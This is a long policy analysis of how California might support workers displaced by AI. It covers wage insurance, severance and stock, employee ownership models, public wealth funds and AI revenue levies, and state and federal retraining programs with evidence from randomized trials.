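Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers displaced by trade, shows how hard it would be to run a similar program for workers displaced by AI. Workers or their representatives had to petition the Department of Labor, and investigators with subpoena power decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. The investigators still needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. They approved about 61% of petitions over the program's life. In 2021, the program served only 21,286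 people and cost $441 million.

It would be harder to certify that AI caused a layoff than that imports did, because a company's use of AI often leaves no record outside the company. The state could rely on SB 951's layoff notices, but if employers had to pay severance for layoffs they listed under "technology displacement", they would have another reason not to use that heading. If the state paid instead, an employer could use the heading to give departing staff a better deal at taxpayers' expense. The notices also wouldn't help people whose employer lost business to a competitor that uses AI.

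Covering everyone who is laid off would be fairer and simpler, since they need much the same help whatever the cause. Wage insurance also limits its own cost to some extent, because a programmer who quickly finds an equally well-paid job receives nothing. If 100,000 Californians received the federal program's average subsidy of about $5,600, it would cost $560 million, less than the state will pay this year in interest on its unemployment loan.

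Who pays for the support affects how employers behave. A company that lays people off pays their severance, which gives it a reason to retrain them instead, but workers may get nothing if it goes bankrupt. A payroll tax spreads the cost among all employers and protects workers at failing companies, but the Legislative Analyst's Office says payroll taxes somewhat reduce employment, especially of low-wage workers. Using general taxes avoids that problem, but the support then competes with schools and health care for state money.

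None of these programs help young people who have never been hired, because they have no severance, no previous wage to insure and often no right to unemployment benefits. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that unemployment insurance claims haven't risen in line with unemployment in 2026, which a slump in hiring could help explain.

### Proposals in 2026

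The California Assembly passed AB 2545, by Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo, in May. The bill would set up an advisory panel to study AI's effects on jobs and recommend policies for displaced workers, according to KHTS Hometown Station's *California Assembly Passes Schiavo's AI Workforce Protection Bill* (2026). The panel's work would overlap with directive 3a, and the bill would not provide payments to workers.

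The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Ron Wyden and three other senators, would require states to replace at least 75% of wages for at least 26 weeks. A state could cap the weekly payment, but at no less than two-thirds of its average weekly wage. If California's average were $1,700, the cap would be at least $1,133. The 52-year-old would then get 62% of their old pay, and up to about $29,500 in total instead of $11,700.

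The higher benefits would have to start by January 2028. The bill would have the federal government pay for extended benefits when unemployment is high, but California's indebted fund would apparently still have to pay for regular benefits. Like the federal bill on reporting AI layoffs, this bill will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

AI companies have also made proposals. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that OpenAI suggested fast-response safety-net programs in April. Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed plan in June, with three levels of response tied mainly to the national unemployment rate. The plan would introduce government-funded wage insurance when unemployment reached around 5%. At around 10%, it would automatically extend unemployment benefits and make monthly payments to people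 whose benefits had run out. Unlike most other proposals, it would also pay new entrants to the workforce who had looked for work and not found it.

Above historical peaks, benefits would gradually move toward the same amount for everyone, on the reasoning that paying people according to their old salaries for years is hard to justify. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share" but doesn't name an amount.

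The trigger for helping new entrants could take effect much too late, because young people are already having trouble getting hired while national unemployment is only about 4%. Anthropic recommends watching other measures as well, such as wages and labor force participation. A trigger based on the hiring of people under 25 would take effect sooner.

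## Giving workers a share of the gains: stock, ownership and public funds

Severance and unemployment benefits replace part of what people lose when they are laid off. Newsom also wanted workers to share in companies' gains from AI, and his order and press release contain four ideas for doing this.

| Idea | Where it appears | Who would benefit | What they would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock as part of severance | Directive 3a | People laid off by companies that issue stock | Shares in their former employer |
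| Employee-owned companies | Directive 10 | Employees of companies that convert | A stake in their employer or its profits |
| Universal basic capital | Press release only | Everyone | A stake in a broad range of assets |
| Using part of AI companies' revenue | Directive 9 | The public, indirectly | AI projects that the market wouldn't fund |

News reports often did not distinguish between these. The Miami Herald, for example, presented universal basic capital as support for people laid off because of AI, although by definition it would go to everyone.

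Employee ownership has the most evidence behind it, but it does little for people who have already lost their jobs. A public fund could reach everyone, but a stake as small as the one OpenAI has offered would probably pay each American less than $10 a year.

### Stock for people who are laid off

Many technology companies pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares in installments, often over four years. Workers who lose their jobs before the last installment normally lose the rest.

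Suppose a company promises a programmer $80,000 of stock in 16 quarterly installments, then lays the programmer off after 18 months. If the share price stays the same, the programmer has received six installments worth $30,000 and loses the other $50,000. As part of severance, the company could hand over the next two installments, worth $10,000, or all ten that remain.

Start-ups more often grant options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed price. Employees who leave typically have about 90 days to use them. A worker with options to buy 10,000 shares at $5 each would have to pay $50,000 soon after losing a paycheck, for shares they may be unable to sell for years. Giving former employees several years to decide would cost the company little cash.

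Equity lets people profit from the automation that replaced them if the share price rises, but if it falls, they would have been better off with cash. Many of the people most exposed to AI, such as support agents working for an outside contractor, have no stock. LWDA could sensibly recommend standards for companies that already grant equity, but stock is a poor substitute for cash severance.

### How employees can buy a company without paying for it

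The most common form of employee ownership in the United States is the employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a retirement plan that invests mainly in the employer's own shares and can borrow money to buy them.

Suppose the owner of a company with 50 equally paid employees wants to retire. An appraiser values the business at $10 million, or $100 for each of its 100,000 shares. The sale could then work like this:

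1. The company sets up a trust for its employees.
2. A bank lends the company $10 million. The company lends the money to the trust, which uses it to buy the owner's shares.
3. Each year, the company pays the trust $1 million plus interest out of its profits. It can generally deduct these payments from its taxable income.
4. The trust uses the payments to repay the loan. Each $1 million releases 10,000 shares into employees' accounts, or 200 per person.

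After eight years, each employee has 1,600 shares. If the business is still worth $10 million but owes $2 million, each share is worth $80 and each employee's account is worth $128,000. Once the company has repaid the loan, each original employee has 2,000 shares worth $200,000. In practice, the seller often lends part of the price because banks are reluctant to finance all of it.

Employees earn full rights to their ESOP accounts over several years. When they leave, a private company has to buy back their shares at the current appraised value. Federal law generally requires payments to start within about a year for people who retire, but an employer can make others wait until the sixth year after they leave and then pay them in five annual installments. A worker laid off in 2027 might therefore get the first payment in 2033 and the last around 2037. Many companies pay sooner, but an ESOP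 account is not designed to provide income during a job search.

If a company lays off a large share of the plan's participants, usually 20% or more, it generally has to give those workers full rights to their accounts, no matter how long they worked there.

### Cooperatives and ownership trusts

Two other structures give workers more say or are simpler to run, but they leave people with less when they go.

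| | ESOP | Worker cooperative | Employee ownership trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the company | A retirement trust with an account for each employee | The members, who usually buy one share each | A trust that keeps the shares permanently |
| Who has the votes | The trustee, on most matters | Each member has one | The trustees, who may include employees |
| What workers get while employed | Shares in their accounts | A share of profits, usually based on hours or pay | Bonuses from profits |
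| What they get on leaving | The value of their shares | Their original stake and any profits held for them | Usually nothing more |

An employee ownership trust never has to buy back shares from workers who leave, so it's cheaper to maintain than an ESOP. But if the company in the example had used a trust, a worker laid off after eight years would have only the bonuses already paid, not the $128,000 account.

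A cooperative gives its members the most control over automation, since they elect the board that decides whether to buy an AI system. They might shorten everyone's hours instead of dismissing colleagues. But members usually have to put in some of their own money, and cooperatives can struggle to raise enough to buy a large company.

### California's unfunded hub

Directive 10 includes a review of regulatory barriers to worker ownership and of how other states support it. A state law had assigned much of this work to GO-Biz's small-business office four years earlier.

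The *California Employee Ownership Act* (2022) created an Employee Ownership Hub to explain employee ownership options to business owners and reduce barriers to using them. The Hub didn't have to do anything until legislators funded it, because the act applied only "upon appropriation by the Legislature". The Senate had passed a broader bill, but the Assembly pared it down, according to *California Employee Ownership Act Becomes Law* by the National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO), a membership and research group. The Senate agreed to the changes on the understanding that someone would try to restore the missing parts through the next budget.

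That didn't happen. NCEO's *California Employee Ownership Program Not Funded* reported that the dropped provisions had included grants of up to $50,000 to study whether a conversion would work. In April 2023, the U.S. Federation of Worker Cooperatives asked supporters to lobby for $5 million because the state had allocated nothing. Legislators amended the law in 2025, but the current text, California Government Code § 12100.33 (2026), still makes the hub depend on an appropriation, and Newsom's order doesn't provide one.

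The state does offer some help through the Employment Training Panel (2026), which in January 2026 invited proposals for grants that included a worker cooperative and employee ownership program.

Colorado offers a modest tax credit to businesses that convert to employee ownership. From 2026, the credit covers 75% of conversion costs, up from 50%, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Tax Incentives for Employee-Owned Businesses*. The maximum is $150,000 for an ESOP and $40,000 for a cooperative or an ownership trust, according to a General Assembly fiscal note. A company that spends $120,000 on lawyers, valuations and other costs of converting to an ESOP would receive a $90,000 credit.

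Colorado's program can give out only $3 million a year, enough for 20 ESOPs if each receives the maximum. Organizations that help businesses convert can also claim up to $167,000 from the same total. A program of the same size per resident would cost California, which has nearly seven times Colorado's population, about $20 million a year.

Layoff notices could also help workers become owners. The federal Employee Ownership Financing Act, introduced in 2025, would require employers with more than 100 employees to tell workers about a planned closure and give them the first chance to buy the business, according to Project Equity's *Public policy*. This could save a profitable company whose owner is retiring. It would do much less for a call center closing because AI can do the work more cheaply, since workers who bought it would face the same competition.

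### Does employee ownership help workers?

Employee-owners tend to be better off than other workers. In 2017, NCEO, which promotes employee ownership, found that workers aged 28 to 34 with employee ownership had median earnings 33% higher than those without it, and median household wealth 92% higher.

Much of the difference may come from factors other than ownership. Lenders finance ESOPs at profitable companies, and an owner who sells to the staff may have treated them well already. People who stay for years also build up larger accounts than those who change jobs often, so the comparison partly reflects who stays.

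Employee ownership seems to have a small positive effect on company performance. Ernest O'Boyle, Pankaj Patel and Erik Gonzalez-Mulé (2016) combined 102 samples covering about 57,000 companies and found a correlation of 0.04 between the two. E. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet (2014) found that small ESOPs at medium-sized companies tended to raise both pay and company value. Large ESOPs had little effect on average, in part because some companies used them to save cash on wages or fend off a takeover.

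Fidan Ana Kurtulus and Douglas Kruse (2017) followed publicly traded US companies through the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Companies with employee ownership cut fewer jobs when unemployment rose, which suggests that they are more willing to keep people through a temporary slump. Like the evidence on shorter hours, this finding is little help in predicting what companies would do when AI permanently reduces the work.

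Employee ownership can leave out the workers whom AI replaces. Suppose an ESOP owned all of the customer-service company that needs only 160 of its 200 agents, and an appraiser valued the company at five times its annual profit. Replacing 40 agents with AI saves $2 million a year, so the company's value would rise by $10 million, or $50,000 for each of 200 equal accounts. That is almost ten months' pay for an agent earning $1,200 a week. But if the company cashed out the 40 laid-off agents before the new appraisal, they would get none of the increase and the remaining 160 would get $62,500 each. GO-Biz could recommend that plans let laid-off workers share in later gains for a few years.

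These gains might not last, because rivals can buy the same software and cut their prices. Young people who would have filled the 40 jobs get nothing.

Ownership also makes workers' savings depend on the same company as their wages. United Airlines employees gave up pay in 1994 in return for 55% of the company's stock. The airline filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and they lost the value of their shares and, in many cases, their jobs. Workers with an ESOP at a translation agency or a software company could suffer the same losses if customers switch to AI.

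Federal law offers limited protection by letting ESOP participants move part of their accounts into other investments once they are 55 and have been in the plan for ten years. The risk is smaller if the company also provides an ordinary retirement plan and hasn't cut wages to pay for the shares.

### Universal basic capital, from CalKIDS to Alaska

Universal basic capital, as SFist describes it, would avoid this problem by spreading the investment across assets such as stocks, bonds or public wealth funds. It could be an account that each person owns, or one large fund that pays everyone a dividend.

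California already gives children savings accounts through CalKIDS. In the order, the Governor describes the program as investing "up to $1,500" for all the state's children, but most get much less. A newborn typically starts with about $100, and low-income public school students get $500. Only low-income students who are both in foster care and homeless get the full $1,500.

The money can be used only for education or training after high school, and most eligible families hadn't claimed their accounts in the program's first years. At a 5% annual return, $500 invested at age six would grow to about $900 by age 18, which might cover some textbooks but wouldn't support someone who couldn't find work.

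Alaska uses the other approach, a public fund. Since the 1970s it has put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which now holds over $89 billion and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, according to a summary of Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Most of what the state draws from the fund each year goes to public services.

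Alaska's Permanent Fund holds about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. California has 39.5 million people, so it would need about $4.7 trillion to match that amount per person. Alaska also owned the oil that paid for its fund, whereas California would have to tax AI companies, buy their shares or persuade them to donate.

The dividend doesn't seem to have stopped Alaskans from working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the first payment in 1982. They found no effect on overall employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason employment held up is that residents spent the money at local businesses, which then needed more staff. The study is good evidence only about small dividends, because a payment large enough to live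 on could affect work quite differently.

### What a stake in AI companies would pay

Several people have proposed funds that would hold shares in AI companies, all of them national. Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would control the shares' voting rights and could oppose decisions likely to cause widespread job loss, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

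Others want companies to give up a smaller share voluntarily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed giving 5% of the company's equity to a US fund, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026). President Trump has also discussed voluntary stakes. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported that his officials considered putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", the new federal investment accounts for children.

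The table shows what such stakes would pay if a fund distributed 5% of its value every year. The first row uses an example from Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), and the second uses an assumed value of $1 trillion for OpenAI.

| Stake | Value | Yearly payment to each American | Yearly payment if only Californians shared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of a $3 trillion company | $60 billion | $9 | $76 |
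| 5% of a $1 trillion company | $50 billion | $7 | $63 |
| 50% of the largest AI companies (Sanders) | $7 trillion | $1,023 | Not applicable |

Only the Sanders bill would produce a payment people would notice, and the estimate of that payment is optimistic. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. If the companies paid dividends of 1.2% of their value, roughly the average for large US companies, each American would get about $246.

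The government would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in value, even though it wouldn't have paid for its shares. The bill's summary is misleading when it claims that the companies would bear such losses rather than the government. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that past technology booms often ended in sharp market declines. It also says that companies or their shareholders might challenge the 50% tax as unconstitutional.

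Altman says he wants Americans to get more of AI's future gains. Speakers on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested he might also be seeking political goodwill or government contracts. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation and weak profits. That worry is reasonable because a government that relies on AI dividends has a financial reason to help the companies grow. Sanders hopes ownership would instead let the public restrain them. The outcome would depend heavily on who sat on the commission.

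Newsom has moved toward the national proposals since signing the order. In June he said the federal government should own a stake in AI companies (Cooper, 2026, *Newsom calls for a national billionaires’ tax*). By late July he was also backing a public fund that would use AI wealth to support displaced workers, though Stocktonia (2026) reported that he gave no details.

### Directive 9: paying for AI the market won't build

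In Directive 9, Newsom asked the Government Operations Agency how to encourage AI that serves the public but that companies have little commercial reason to build. The order's recitals mention AI safety, climate change, clean water, food security and health. The directive's purpose differs from that of the funds above because any money the state raised would support such projects, and workers would benefit only as members of the public. The agency had to consult academics and the private sector, but the directive doesn't mention unions.

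It lists three options. The first, public-private partnerships, could include a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Governments and charities committed $1.5 billion in advance in this way to speed up the supply of pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. California could similarly promise to pay for a system that reliably detects leaks in small towns' water pipes, and would owe nothing if nobody built one.

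The second is a voluntary or mandatory program that directs part of AI companies' revenue to beneficial uses. A company could meet a voluntary target by donating staff time or computing power. A mandatory charge would need a new law. If the charge counted as a tax, two-thirds of each house of the Legislature would have to approve it, unless voters passed it themselves.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in a 2025 interview that governments might take around 3% of AI companies' revenue. In the order, Newsom conservatively put the industry's size at $375 billion a year worldwide. Even if California could collect 3% of all that revenue, it would raise $11.25 billion, or $285 per resident. The state could tax only a small part of it, so the money would achieve more if it funded particular projects than if it were paid out to everyone.

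Tom Steyer, a billionaire who ran for governor this year, proposed a related charge for a different purpose. His "token tax" would have taken a fraction of a cent for each unit of data that large AI companies processed, his campaign said in *Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan*. The money would have gone into a state wealth fund that would invest in housing, education and other services and might pay cash dividends, according to Gizmodo. Steyer spent over $200 million of his own money and came third in the June primary, Mission Local reported.

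A charge per token is harder to set than a charge on revenue because AI prices keep falling. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens is 1% of the price when a million tokens sell for $10, but 10% if the price drops to $1. A percentage charge on revenue adjusts automatically as prices change. Either charge would take cash from companies that are still making losses, while giving up shares would not.

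The third option is dedicated computing power for public-interest research. California took a first step in SB 53, its 2025 AI safety law, which proposes a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The law calls for a plan by January 2027, but the work depends on funding, as it does under the Employee Ownership Act.

Renting 1,000 advanced chips around the clock would cost about $26 million a year at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The Congressional Research Service estimates that major US technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. A public cluster couldn't compete with them in training the largest models, but it could let university researchers test existing models or build smaller ones for specific problems. The state would need to keep paying for it because chips become outdated within a few years.

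### Would a state levy drive companies away?

The closest recent test is Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on most of the wealth of California's billionaires, including their stakes in companies. Voters rejected it in November (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). The California Democratic Party endorsed it, while Newsom and Becerra opposed it (Fortune, 2026).

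Newsom objected that the state would get a one-time windfall, then lose revenue for years as rich taxpayers left. Bloomberg Government's *Wealth Tax Would Cause California’s Rich to Flee, Newsom Warns* (2026) quotes him at length.

Some did leave before the vote. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that departures could reduce the proposed tax's expected revenue by about a quarter. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, would have owed about $25 billion between them. Supporters had tried to prevent this loss by applying the tax to anyone who lived in California at the start of 2026, but the California Budget Center expected a court challenge to that rule.

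This is only indirect evidence about a levy on AI companies. A person can avoid a wealth tax by moving, but a company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still owe a levy on its sales to Californian customers. A levy on companies based in California, or on data centers there, would be much easier to avoid. Taxing sales carries a legal risk, because federal law bars states from imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce.

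Political resistance may be a bigger obstacle than companies leaving. In a July poll, most Americans thought AI companies should hand over half their stock (Tilo, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, 2026). But opponents of Proposition 40 outspent its supporters by more than 10 to 1 (LAist, *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax*, 2026), and AI companies could afford a similar campaign. The union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028.

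### If income shifts from labor to capital

The best argument for public ownership is that it works as insurance. If AI does more of the work, a larger share of income may go to company owners instead of employees. Payroll taxes would then raise less just as more people needed help, while a fund that owned shares would grow. If AI disappointed, the fund would be worth little, but fewer people would need it.

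Labor's share of US business income has fallen since about 2000. Economists disagree about the causes, but most of the decline came before today's AI. There is no sign yet of widespread layoffs caused by AI, so the case for a fund depends mainly on what AI might do later. But shares would be more expensive to buy or tax once the gains were obvious, which is a reason not to wait for proof.

Most of the proposed dividends would also make up for only a small part of a large shift in income from workers to owners. California's economy produces roughly $4 trillion a year. If five percentage points of that moved from workers to owners, workers would lose about $200 billion a year, or $5,100 per resident. Some would get part of it back through their pensions and investments, but the $1,023 from Sanders's fund would replace only a fifth of the loss per resident.

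The gap is even wider for someone who loses a job. Twenty years of Sanders's dividend would total about $20,000, while the 52-year-old office worker could expect to lose roughly $133,000 in earnings. Neighbors who kept their jobs would get the same $20,000.

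## Retraining office workers

A yearly dividend would do little for someone who has just lost a $62,400 job. They mostly need another job that pays about as well, and for many office workers that means learning different work. Directives 3d and 5 deal with this retraining.

California's public training system can pay for short courses, but only for a small share of the people losing office jobs. In randomized trials, the best results came from programs that trained carefully chosen people for jobs that employers wanted to fill. Simply offering people money for courses did little. Counselors also have to decide which jobs to train people for, and AI may change those jobs too.

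### From the layoff notice to a course

A customer-support representative, one of the 60 in the layoff-notice example, earns $1,200 a week and will lose the job on June 1, 2027. In this scenario, the site is in the area served by Alameda County's workforce board, one of 45 in the state, and the board's staff hold the promised orientation by May 2.

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main federal law on job training, funds this early help, known as Rapid Response. Boards can also use some of the money to train people who still have jobs, according to EDD's *Rapid Response and Layoff Aversion Funds* (2026). If the company had contacted the board while still testing the software, some of the 60 workers might have moved into other jobs there.

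The representative can qualify as a dislocated worker on receiving a layoff notice, before the job ends. People who lose their jobs in a closure or a substantial layoff don't have to meet the usual test of being unlikely to return to the same work. Nobody has to prove that AI caused the job loss. Graduates who have never had a job don't qualify, although WIOA's separate programs for adults and young people may help them.

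A counselor at a local job center can help with applications right away. The board can pay for a course only after concluding that the representative probably can't find a job at similar pay without one. The representative then picks a course from the state's list of approved providers, and the board pays the school, up to a limit that each board sets.

Approval of a training course doesn't guarantee its quality. In 2024, CalMatters found that job centers had spent federal money on courses to train truck drivers and nursing assistants at for-profit schools, some of which were under investigation. Some of the nursing assistants earned less than $30,000 after graduating.

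Timing can also be a problem. If the next suitable course starts on August 23, the representative will already have been out of work for 12 weeks. A 14-week course would end in late November, about a week before the 26 weeks of unemployment benefits run out. California lets people in approved training collect benefits without looking for work. It can also extend their benefits by up to 26 weeks, but only if they ask about training before they receive their 16th weekly payment.

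### How far the money goes

California gets $259.2 million in WIOA money for dislocated workers in 2026–27, according to EDD's *WIOA Formula Allocations* (2026). The state passes 60% of it ($155.5 million) to local boards and keeps the rest for Rapid Response and statewide projects. EDD's *Youth, Adult, and Dislocated Worker Activities Final Allocations* lists about $4.1 million for Alameda's board and $6.7 million for Fresno's.

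State law requires boards to spend the equivalent of 30% of their adult and dislocated-worker money on training, though part of that can come from other sources. In WIOA's adult program, training cost an average of $2,469 per person nationwide in the year to June 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Statewide Performance Report*. At that price, 30% of the dislocated-worker money would train about 19,000 Californians a year, including 490 in the Alameda area. People in occupations highly exposed to AI file about 50,000 unemployment claims a month. Many of them don't need a course, but the system can't train most of those who do.

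Boards don't always spend WIOA dislocated worker funds on dislocated workers. In March 2026, Los Angeles County staff asked to move $4.4 million of these funds to the adult program, where demand was higher (Grigoryan, 2026, *Transfer of WIOA Dislocated Worker Funds to WIOA Adult Program*). One possible reason is that many people who lose office jobs never visit a job center.

Most of the state's own grants go to groups other than office workers. The California Workforce Development Board's *Results Achieved Under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA)* (2026) lists programs for health care workers, farmworkers, veterans, young adults and people with criminal records. It also lists a fund for displaced oil and gas workers, which is the closest precedent for a program for people whose occupation is shrinking.

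According to EDD's *Workforce Services Information Notice* (2026), 70.6% of the Californians who left the dislocated-worker program had a job in the second quarter afterward. Their median earnings were $10,850 for the quarter, or about $835 a week. A representative earning that median would make 30% less than before.

Finding work is also harder in California than in most of the country. The state had 1.5 unemployed people for every job opening in 2024, compared with 0.9 nationally, according to the National Association of State Workforce Agencies' *2025 State of the Workforce*.

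### EDD's AI playbook

Directive 5 requires EDD to work with the local boards to develop an "AI playbook" for helping dislocated workers from exposed occupations. In June, EDD chose the California Workforce Association, a group that works with the boards, to write a "California AI Workforce Blueprint". The association's *Blueprint Design Team · Charter* describes the project as "anchored in" the order, so the blueprint is probably the playbook under another name.

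The award is $749,938, all federal money. EDD's *California Invests in the Future by Preparing Workers and Employers* describes a framework intended to help boards build expertise, track AI-related trends and coordinate with one another. Three boards are to receive $50,000 each to help design it, according to the California Workforce Association's *California AI Workforce Blueprint*.

The boards scheduled their first design meeting for August 12, community meetings starting August 31, and an in-person session on September 8. The charter describes how the boards will write the Blueprint, but not what advice it will contain or when it will be finished.

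A counselor advising a laid-off support agent would get much more help from a playbook with specific local information than from general advice about the changing nature of work. The most useful playbook would list local employers that have recently hired former support agents, the courses those people took and what they now earn. It would also name courses that boards should stop paying for because graduates can't find the jobs they trained for.

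### Workforce Pell Grants

Federal Pell Grants help low-income students pay for college, but they used to exclude most short job-training courses. Since July 1, 2026, Workforce Pell Grants can cover courses of 150 to 599 hours that last at least eight weeks but less than 15. Unlike ordinary Pell Grants, they are open to people who already have a bachelor's degree, so a laid-off marketing assistant with a degree may qualify.

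Pell awards for a full year range from $740 to $7,395, and colleges reduce them for shorter courses. For a 300-hour course, a third of the standard 900-hour year, the maximum is about $2,465. The customer-support representative might get nothing at first, because the aid formula uses income from two years earlier and $62,400 is too much for a single person to qualify. The representative can ask the college's aid office to take the job loss into account.

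A course has to meet three main standards, set out in TICAS's *Financial Aid for Workforce Programs* (2026), a guide from a college-affordability group:

- At least 70% of students complete it.
- At least 70% of those who complete it find jobs.
- Tuition and fees don't exceed the amount by which graduates' median earnings, adjusted for local prices, are above 150% of the federal poverty level.

Gallegos reports in *Some students may receive Workforce Pell federal aid* that colleges have one and a half times a course's normal length to get students through it, and that job placement is measured 180 days after completion. The federal earnings test doesn't start until 2030–31.

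These standards are fairly low. A course can pass the completion and placement tests even if only 49 of every 100 students both finish and find work (0.7 × 0.7). The earnings test uses 150% of the poverty level, which is about $23,500 for a single person. If graduates typically earn $29,500, less than half the representative's old pay, the course can charge up to $6,000 and still pass, before any price adjustment.

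Many existing courses are too short to qualify for Workforce Pell. St. Paul College in Minnesota found that none of its workforce courses qualified, according to Michigan Public's *'Workforce Pell' kicks off, but colleges find that few programs qualify* (2026). Its nursing-assistant course is 112 hours long, so the college plans to combine it with a course for medication aides. The combined course may produce better-qualified graduates, but they will start work later.

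Courses must also have existed for at least a year, according to the National Governors Association's *Workforce Pell* (2026). A college that designs a course next spring for people displaced by AI will have to run it for a year before its students can get these grants.

California missed the July start of Workforce Pell. The federal government had published its final rules only on May 19, according to the American Institutes for Research's *Workforce Pell*. The state's student aid director told CalMatters that California was "really behind". More than two dozen states had started by early August. California's task force planned its first meeting for August 19 and hoped to pay its first students in the fall.

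On October 15, the state opened a portal where colleges can apply to have their courses approved for Workforce Pell Grants, according to the California Student Aid Commission's *California Opens New Workforce Pell Grant Application Portal for Institutions* (2026). Each course also needs federal approval before its students can get the grants. Gallegos reported that as many as 3,000 community college courses might qualify.

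California also has its own job training grant, Cal Grant C, which pays community college students up to $1,094 for books and equipment. Starting this school year, it covers courses as short as eight weeks, including ones that don't earn college credit, according to the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office (2026). But the state makes only 7,761 new awards a year, and CalMatters reported that about 225,000 students were potentially eligible even under the old rules. TICAS warns that the expansion could pay for short courses that fail the federal tests.

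### Learning while earning

The Employment Training Panel can help before a layoff. Employers fund it through a tax of at most $7 a year per worker. It generally pays an employer for training only if the trainee stays in a job for about 90 days afterward. If the customer-service company retrained ten agents to handle complex complaints, then dismissed them a month later, the panel would normally pay it nothing for their training. The panel can therefore do less for people whose employer has already decided to let them go.

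Apprentices earn wages while they learn, often for several years. In the order, the Governor says his administration has supported more than 674,000 "earn-and-learn" opportunities, including over 250,000 registered apprenticeships. These totals don't show how many people finished or what they earned afterward. Many traditional apprenticeships are in construction, where beginners often start at around half of full pay, so the representative's income could fall sharply at first.

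Local boards can also subsidize on-the-job training, usually by paying up to half of a new employee's wages. If the representative takes a $900-a-week job that needs 12 weeks of training, the board could pay the employer $5,400. That is more than twice the average cost of a WIOA course, but the representative would already have a job.

Directive 12 asks colleges to consider including on-the-job training in their degrees. In 2025, the University of California started Degree Plus, a two-year pilot that combines a bachelor's degree with a skills certificate and a paid internship. Such training could help young people, because an employer that is reluctant to train a beginner may hire someone who has already done the work. But companies that need fewer beginners may also offer fewer internships.

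The service placements in directive 3c would come partly through California Volunteers, the state's volunteering and service agency. One existing program, College Corps, pays students up to $10,000 for 450 hours of community work, or about $22 an hour.

A placement, like a subsidized job, may do little for someone's prospects once it ends, so the state should check how many participants later get ordinary jobs. A placement would suit a recent graduate better than a 45-year-old with a mortgage.

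### Courses in AI literacy

The order cites agreements with Nvidia, Adobe, Google, IBM and Microsoft to expand AI-literacy training at California State University and the community colleges. *Gov. Newsom introduces new initiative to help California's workforce* (Madden, 2025) reports that Newsom promoted this partnership in August 2025. The companies have a commercial reason to take part, since students who learn on their products may keep using them.

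In July 2026, the California Labor & Workforce Development Agency (LWDA) started a separate pilot with Amazon Web Services, the education-software company Instructure and public colleges. It offers a short online course to an initial group of 500 people in the San Diego area, some of whom are claiming unemployment benefits. They learn to protect private data and to use AI for work and job applications, and receive a certificate called a "micro-credential" (*California launches first-in-nation AI literacy micro-credential program*, 2026).

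The U.S. Department of Labor encourages workforce boards to spend WIOA money on AI literacy training, according to its *US Department of Labor promotes AI literacy across the American workforce*. EDD's *DOL Free Artificial Intelligence Literacy Course* (2026) recommends the department's free course to the boards. The course is delivered by text message and takes ten minutes a day for a week.

These courses are cheap, and someone who has never used a chatbot could learn something useful in 70 minutes. But a certificate that almost anyone can earn quickly won't set an applicant apart. There is no good evidence yet that such courses lead to jobs. LWDA could test its own courses by comparing the San Diego claimants with similar claimants who weren't offered a place.

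### What the trials found

The largest American trial of these services gives little support for simply paying for courses. Kenneth Fortson and colleagues (2017) evaluated the federal adult and dislocated-worker programs that came before WIOA. They randomly assigned about 35,000 people in 28 local areas to three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get one-on-one help from staff, and the third could get all of this plus money for training.

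In the trial, one-on-one help raised earnings, but adding money for training made no detectable difference over 30 months. That may be too short to see the benefits of a long course. Many people in the other groups also found different ways to pay for courses, so the trial measured the effect of access to this funding, not the full value of training. Still, the results support paying for more counselors rather than more courses if a board has to choose.

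Sector-based programs have done much better. They prepare people for jobs in one industry, work closely with its employers, screen applicants and help trainees find work. In the WorkAdvance trial, Richard Hendra and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,564 low-income people to four such programs or to a comparison group. In the second year, those offered a place earned 14% more on average than the comparison group. Per Scholas in New York, which trained people for computer-support jobs, had the best results, raising earnings by 26%.

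Project QUEST in San Antonio supports people through longer community college courses, mainly in health care. Anne Roder and Mark Elliott (2019) followed 410 applicants who had been randomly accepted or turned down. Those accepted earned less at first because they were studying, but nine years after enrolling they earned about $5,000 a year more than those turned down.

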